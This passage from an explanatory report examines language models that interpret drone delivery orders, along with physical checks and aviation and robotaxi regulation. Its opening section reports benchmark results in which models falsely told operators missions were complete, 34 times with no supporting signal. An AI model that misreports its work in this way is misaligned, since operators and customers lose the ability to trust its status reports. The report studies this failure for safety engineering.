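Of the 1,037 trials, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model told the operator that the mission was complete. (It is a coincidence that the server also refused commands in 62 trials.) Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts and found three causes:

| Basis for the model's report | Trials |
|---|---|
| The server wrongly reported that the mission was complete | 5 |
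| A true message from the server looked like a report of completion | 23 |
| Nothing from the server supported the report | 34 |

When an accurate message misled a model, it was usually "success". The server returned this as soon as it accepted a command to move, before the drone had moved. Some models treated it as confirmation that the drone had arrived, so they sent the next command too early. One model reported that the mission was complete while giving the drone's position as 1,209 m from the launch point.

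A developer can fix part of this with better wording, such as "command accepted" and "arrived at target". Fixing the 34 unsupported reports requires taking the status from the software that tracks the flight.

A customer's app should show "delivered" only after the drone's own measurements confirm that the parcel has gone. A latch sensor can confirm this, and so can a drop in motor power. Under the hover formula of Dorling and colleagues, a 10 kg drone that releases a 3 kg box needs about a third less power, since $(10/13)^{3/2}\approx0.67$. If the power doesn't fall, the box is probably still attached. Neither measurement shows that the drone is at the right house.

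### Where a fixed script does better

Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote a script that called the same functions in a fixed sequence without a model. It passed all eight missions it ran on ArduPilot. On PX4, it passed all 40 runs after the team fixed faults in the server. It was faster than the models, and its timing was exact.

Conventional software also did better on long flights. After a script started one survey, the server completed all 37.8 minutes of it, even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. Models supervised nine scored flights of the benchmark's own long mission, and three of the flights passed.

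The model was useful when the task left a detail for it to work out. In one mission, it had to find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return, and 37 of 51 trials passed. A complete order to fly from node 7 to node 14 leaves no such detail to work out, so these results support using the model to interpret the request and conventional software to fly the route.

The pass rates are probably too high. Ramos Silva and Burke changed some rules after flights had taken place, and they repeated failed or interrupted trials but never replaced a pass with a new result. If a model passes a mission 80% of the time and gets a second try after each failure, its apparent pass rate is

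$$1-(1-0.8)^2=0.96$$

even if nothing else has changed. Many of the repeats followed genuine repairs to the server, so the real effect is harder to estimate. Of 49 PX4 trials that had failed before one repair, 22 passed on the second attempt, 20 failed again and 7 gave no valid result. The team also happened to repeat 17 trials that had passed, and 3 of them failed.

The same two researchers built the system, wrote the attacks and ran the tests. They didn't test a change of plan in flight or ambiguous instructions, such as a request for "the hospital" in a town with two hospitals. A model might help or do harm with such a request.

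### Small models on local computers

In *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, Lim, Khor and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a harder task with simpler commands. A drone running PX4 had to find an object among obstacles and come within half a metre of it. At each step, one model could turn the drone by up to 90 degrees or move it by up to 3 metres. A second model checked whether the object was in the camera's view.

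| Model giving the commands | Valid commands (%) | Successful missions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 100 | 30–40 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 100 | 30–35 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 100 | 30–35 |
| DeepSeek-LLM, 7B | 38 | 0–5 |

The ranges cover pairings with three vision models. Each pairing flew only 20 simulated missions, so a 40% success rate is eight successes, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 20% and 60%. The differences between the first three models are therefore very weak evidence that one is better than another.

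A command counted as valid if it had the right form and a permitted size, so "Move 3 m" was valid even when the object was 1 m away. Some missions failed because the drone stopped short or flew too far, and others because the vision model misjudged whether the object was there. A limit of 3 m per move restricts how far one mistake can take the drone, but doesn't ensure that the move is correct.

These success rates aren't directly comparable with DroneServer's, because Lim and colleagues had the model work out every turn and distance, while DroneServer lets a model name a point and leaves the flying to the autopilot. Small models also struggled with DroneServer. Ramos Silva and Burke ran three on a laptop and tested them on eight missions. Two passed only the take-off and geofence missions, and the third passed one. The models that passed the geofence mission did so because the server refused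 their commands.

Offering the models fewer functions didn't reliably help. With 25 functions instead of 98, Gemma 4 E4B improved from 2 to 8 passes in 15 trials, but Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 4 to 2 and Llama 3.1 8B passed none either way. These results give a company that wants to run its parser on a cheap local computer a good reason not to let the same model fly the drone. They don't show that the parser would fail this often, since filling in five fields is a much easier task.

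### Checks at pickup and delivery

Equipment can check a delivery order against the physical world twice, when the box is loaded and when it is unloaded.

At pickup, staff can weigh the box on a scale, or the drone can weigh it by hovering briefly just above the pad. If a 10 kg drone lifts a box that is listed at 3 kg but weighs 8 kg, hovering takes $(18/13)^{3/2}\approx1.63$ times the expected power, and the drone should land immediately. Hovering is less precise than a scale because a 5% error in the expected power, perhaps from wind or worn propellers, shifts the estimated weight by about 0.4 kg.

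At the destination, the drone can use its camera or other sensors to look for people, pets, wires, water and anything else that makes the drop unsafe. That could have prevented the delivery into a swimming pool. This inspection rarely detects a wrong address, because the wrong garden can also be safe for a drop. A printed marker on the landing pad would help if the drone had drifted to the neighbouring pad, but not if the order named the wrong station, because the marker there would match the order.

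A recipient code can detect a wrong address. The customer gets a four-digit code when placing the order and passes it to the recipient. The drone releases the parcel only after someone at the site enters the code on a phone or keypad. If the parser wrote 15 instead of 14, nobody at node 15 has the code. With three attempts allowed, a stranger has a 0.03% chance of guessing it.

The code has to go to the customer or to a recipient whose contact details didn't come from the parsed destination. If the model parses node 14 as node 15 and the system sends the code to whoever is registered there, the people at node 15 get a valid code for someone else's box. The code should also work only from a phone near the drone or a keypad on the pad. Otherwise, the real recipient at node 14 might enter it on seeing that the drone has "arrived", even though it is at node 15.

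Requiring a code means someone has to be there for the delivery, which removes much of the convenience when the parcel could have waited in the garden. A company might therefore require codes for prescription medicines but not for shampoo.

If the box can't be delivered safely or nobody enters the code, the drone should return with the parcel. This affects the energy plan, because the drone would otherwise fly home empty. Since energy per metre grows in proportion to mass, bringing back a box of $m$ kilograms over two legs of equal length raises a 10 kg drone's energy for the trip by a factor of

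$$\frac{2(10+m)}{(10+m)+10}$$

A drone that brings a 3 kg box back undelivered uses 1.13 times as much battery as one that returns empty, so a trip planned to use 80% of the battery uses 90%. For an 8 kg box, the factor is 1.29, and the same trip would need 103%. A feasibility check that limits the normal trip to 80% of the battery therefore isn't enough for boxes above about 6.7 kg, even before counting the time spent hovering at the door. The check should assume the drone carries the box both ways.

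### Errors that pass every geofence

The next table lists these checks alongside errors from earlier in the chain. In each case, the order has already passed the checks in code, and a person has approved it without noticing the error.

| Error in the order | Geofence | Weighing | Drop-site inspection | Recipient code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An address outside the service area | Stops it | No effect | Not reached | Not reached |
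| Station 15 instead of 14 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| The same street in the next town | No effect if the company serves both | No effect | Stops it only if the site is unsafe | Stops it |
| 3 kg instead of 8 kg | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| 5 am instead of 5 pm | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it if nobody answers |
| "Keep it upright" left out | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

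The most important case is a wrong address that the geofence permits. A company has to draw its geofence around every place it serves, so all 36 stations are inside it. Even a perfectly reliable fence can't catch the error when the parser confuses one station with another.

A tighter fence wouldn't necessarily stop a drone from going to the wrong station. The company could restrict each drone to a narrow corridor from its pickup to its destination, which would help against navigation faults, but software would calculate that corridor from the order. If the order named node 15 by mistake, the corridor would lead to node 15.

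A fence can catch more of the parser's errors if its boundary comes from information other than the request. A pharmacy's system could restrict each patient's deliveries to that patient's registered home or a clinic. If the parser picked a stranger's address across town, the drone wouldn't leave. This restriction would fail for a patient who had moved, and it wouldn't suit a customer who sends presents to different friends.

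More generally, run-time assurance does not catch a wrong command that the aircraft can carry out safely. F3269 concerns keeping the aircraft in a safe state. If a drone flies a legal route to the wrong garden and lowers the parcel gently, it stays in a safe state throughout, so a flight-safety monitor would not intervene.

### What the aviation standards ask

F3269 is a voluntary design standard and doesn't give anyone permission to fly. ASTM requires the developer to set the assurance level of the safety parts through a safety assessment. Ramos Silva and Burke say that DroneServer falls short of the standard because they didn't develop its checks to such a level, and because the server mostly refuses commands instead of handing control to a recovery function. Refusing commands doesn't help if, for example, wind pushes a drone towards the fence without any command from the model.

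No published aviation standard yet covers how to assure AI itself. A joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in November 2026. Its first version covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and don't change in service. This leaves out much of what matters for a language model.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance that goes further. EASA (2026) sorts AI in aviation into four levels:

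| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person with information or a decision |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

A parser that fills in an order for a dispatcher to approve looks most like EASA's Level 1. If the order goes straight to a drone, the system is closer to Level 3, even though the model does the same work. EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the AI. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, which is consistent with evidence that some customers and dispatchers approve orders without reading them.

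The newest version of this guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's AI Concept Paper, adds Level 3. The draft isn't binding, and according to EASA, the comment period ended on 12 August 2026. Ramos Silva and Burke report that the draft treats a large general-purpose language model as an off-the-shelf component, because the user can't control how the developer built it. An aircraft system could use such a model only where an error would cause no more than a slight loss of safety.

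If the planner relies on the parser for the weight, a wrong value could bring down a drone, which is far more than a slight loss of safety. If a scale supplies the weight and the drone won't take off when the parser's value differs from the scale's, the parser's error causes a delay. The same model might then be acceptable because the planner no longer relies on it for the weight.

In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.

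To fly a delivery drone in Europe now, a company usually needs an authorisation based on SORA, the specific operations risk assessment. SORA looks at the whole operation, not just the software:

1. The company describes where, how high and with what aircraft it wants to fly.
2. It estimates the risk to people on the ground, mainly from the drone's size and speed and how many people live below.
3. It estimates the risk of meeting other aircraft.
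4. It combines the two into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL.
5. It shows that it meets a list of safety objectives, with stronger evidence at higher levels.

The Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) determines what evidence a company needs for the drone's design, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA says the national authority then assesses the case and issues the authorisation. In *Regular update of the AMC & GM*, EASA proposed adopting SORA 2.5, a newer version of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment that is meant to simplify the process.

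SORA would catch a parser error that sends drones over a crowded area outside the approved zone. It is much less useful when a drone goes to node 15 instead of node 14. Both flights may pose the same risk to people below, so a company with an excellent SORA assessment could still deliver one parcel in a hundred to the wrong place.

### US rules for drones in December 2026

The United States still has no general rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial operators need an individual waiver from the Part 107 rules. Companies can't use that waiver to deliver other people's parcels for pay. Such deliveries normally require an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for small charter and cargo airlines, and exemptions from requirements written for aircraft with pilots on board.

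The planned replacement is Part 108, which the U.S. Department of Transportation describes as performance-based rules for low-altitude flights, including package delivery, and for the traffic management services that support them. According to Holland & Knight's (2025) summary, the 2025 proposal would let drones weigh up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg) with their payload and fly up to 400 feet (122 m) above the ground. Operators would need a permit or a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

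The FAA missed its 7 December 2026 deadline to issue the final Part 108 rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 8 December. A drone industry association called for immediate publication, while an association of private pilots wanted the FAA to revise the proposal first.

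Their main dispute is over when drones must give way to crewed aircraft. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) explains that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilots' association wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The outcome will affect what equipment a delivery drone carries, but not how its operator has to check a customer's address.

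### Rules for robotaxis

Robotaxis in the United States come under both federal and state rules. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and requires companies to report certain crashes. It doesn't approve driving software before a company uses it. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards written for vehicles with human drivers.

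States decide whether autonomous vehicles may carry passengers without a driver. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department and, for a passenger service, a separate permit from its utilities commission. The manufacturer has to certify that the car can't drive itself outside the conditions and areas it was designed for, so a geofence is effectively a legal requirement. The car must also be able to reach a safe stop if its driving system fails, much like a recovery function on a drone.

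A 2024 California law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials close an area to driverless cars during a trip, for example around a fire. From July 2026, officials can send a company a message closing the area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Texas introduced state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026, and companies there must certify, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure.

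These rules limit where a robotaxi drives and how it behaves on the road. The car could follow all of them and still take a passenger who said "Church Street" to the wrong Church Street in the same service area. The passenger would still need to see the destination before setting off and be able to change it or get out during the ride.
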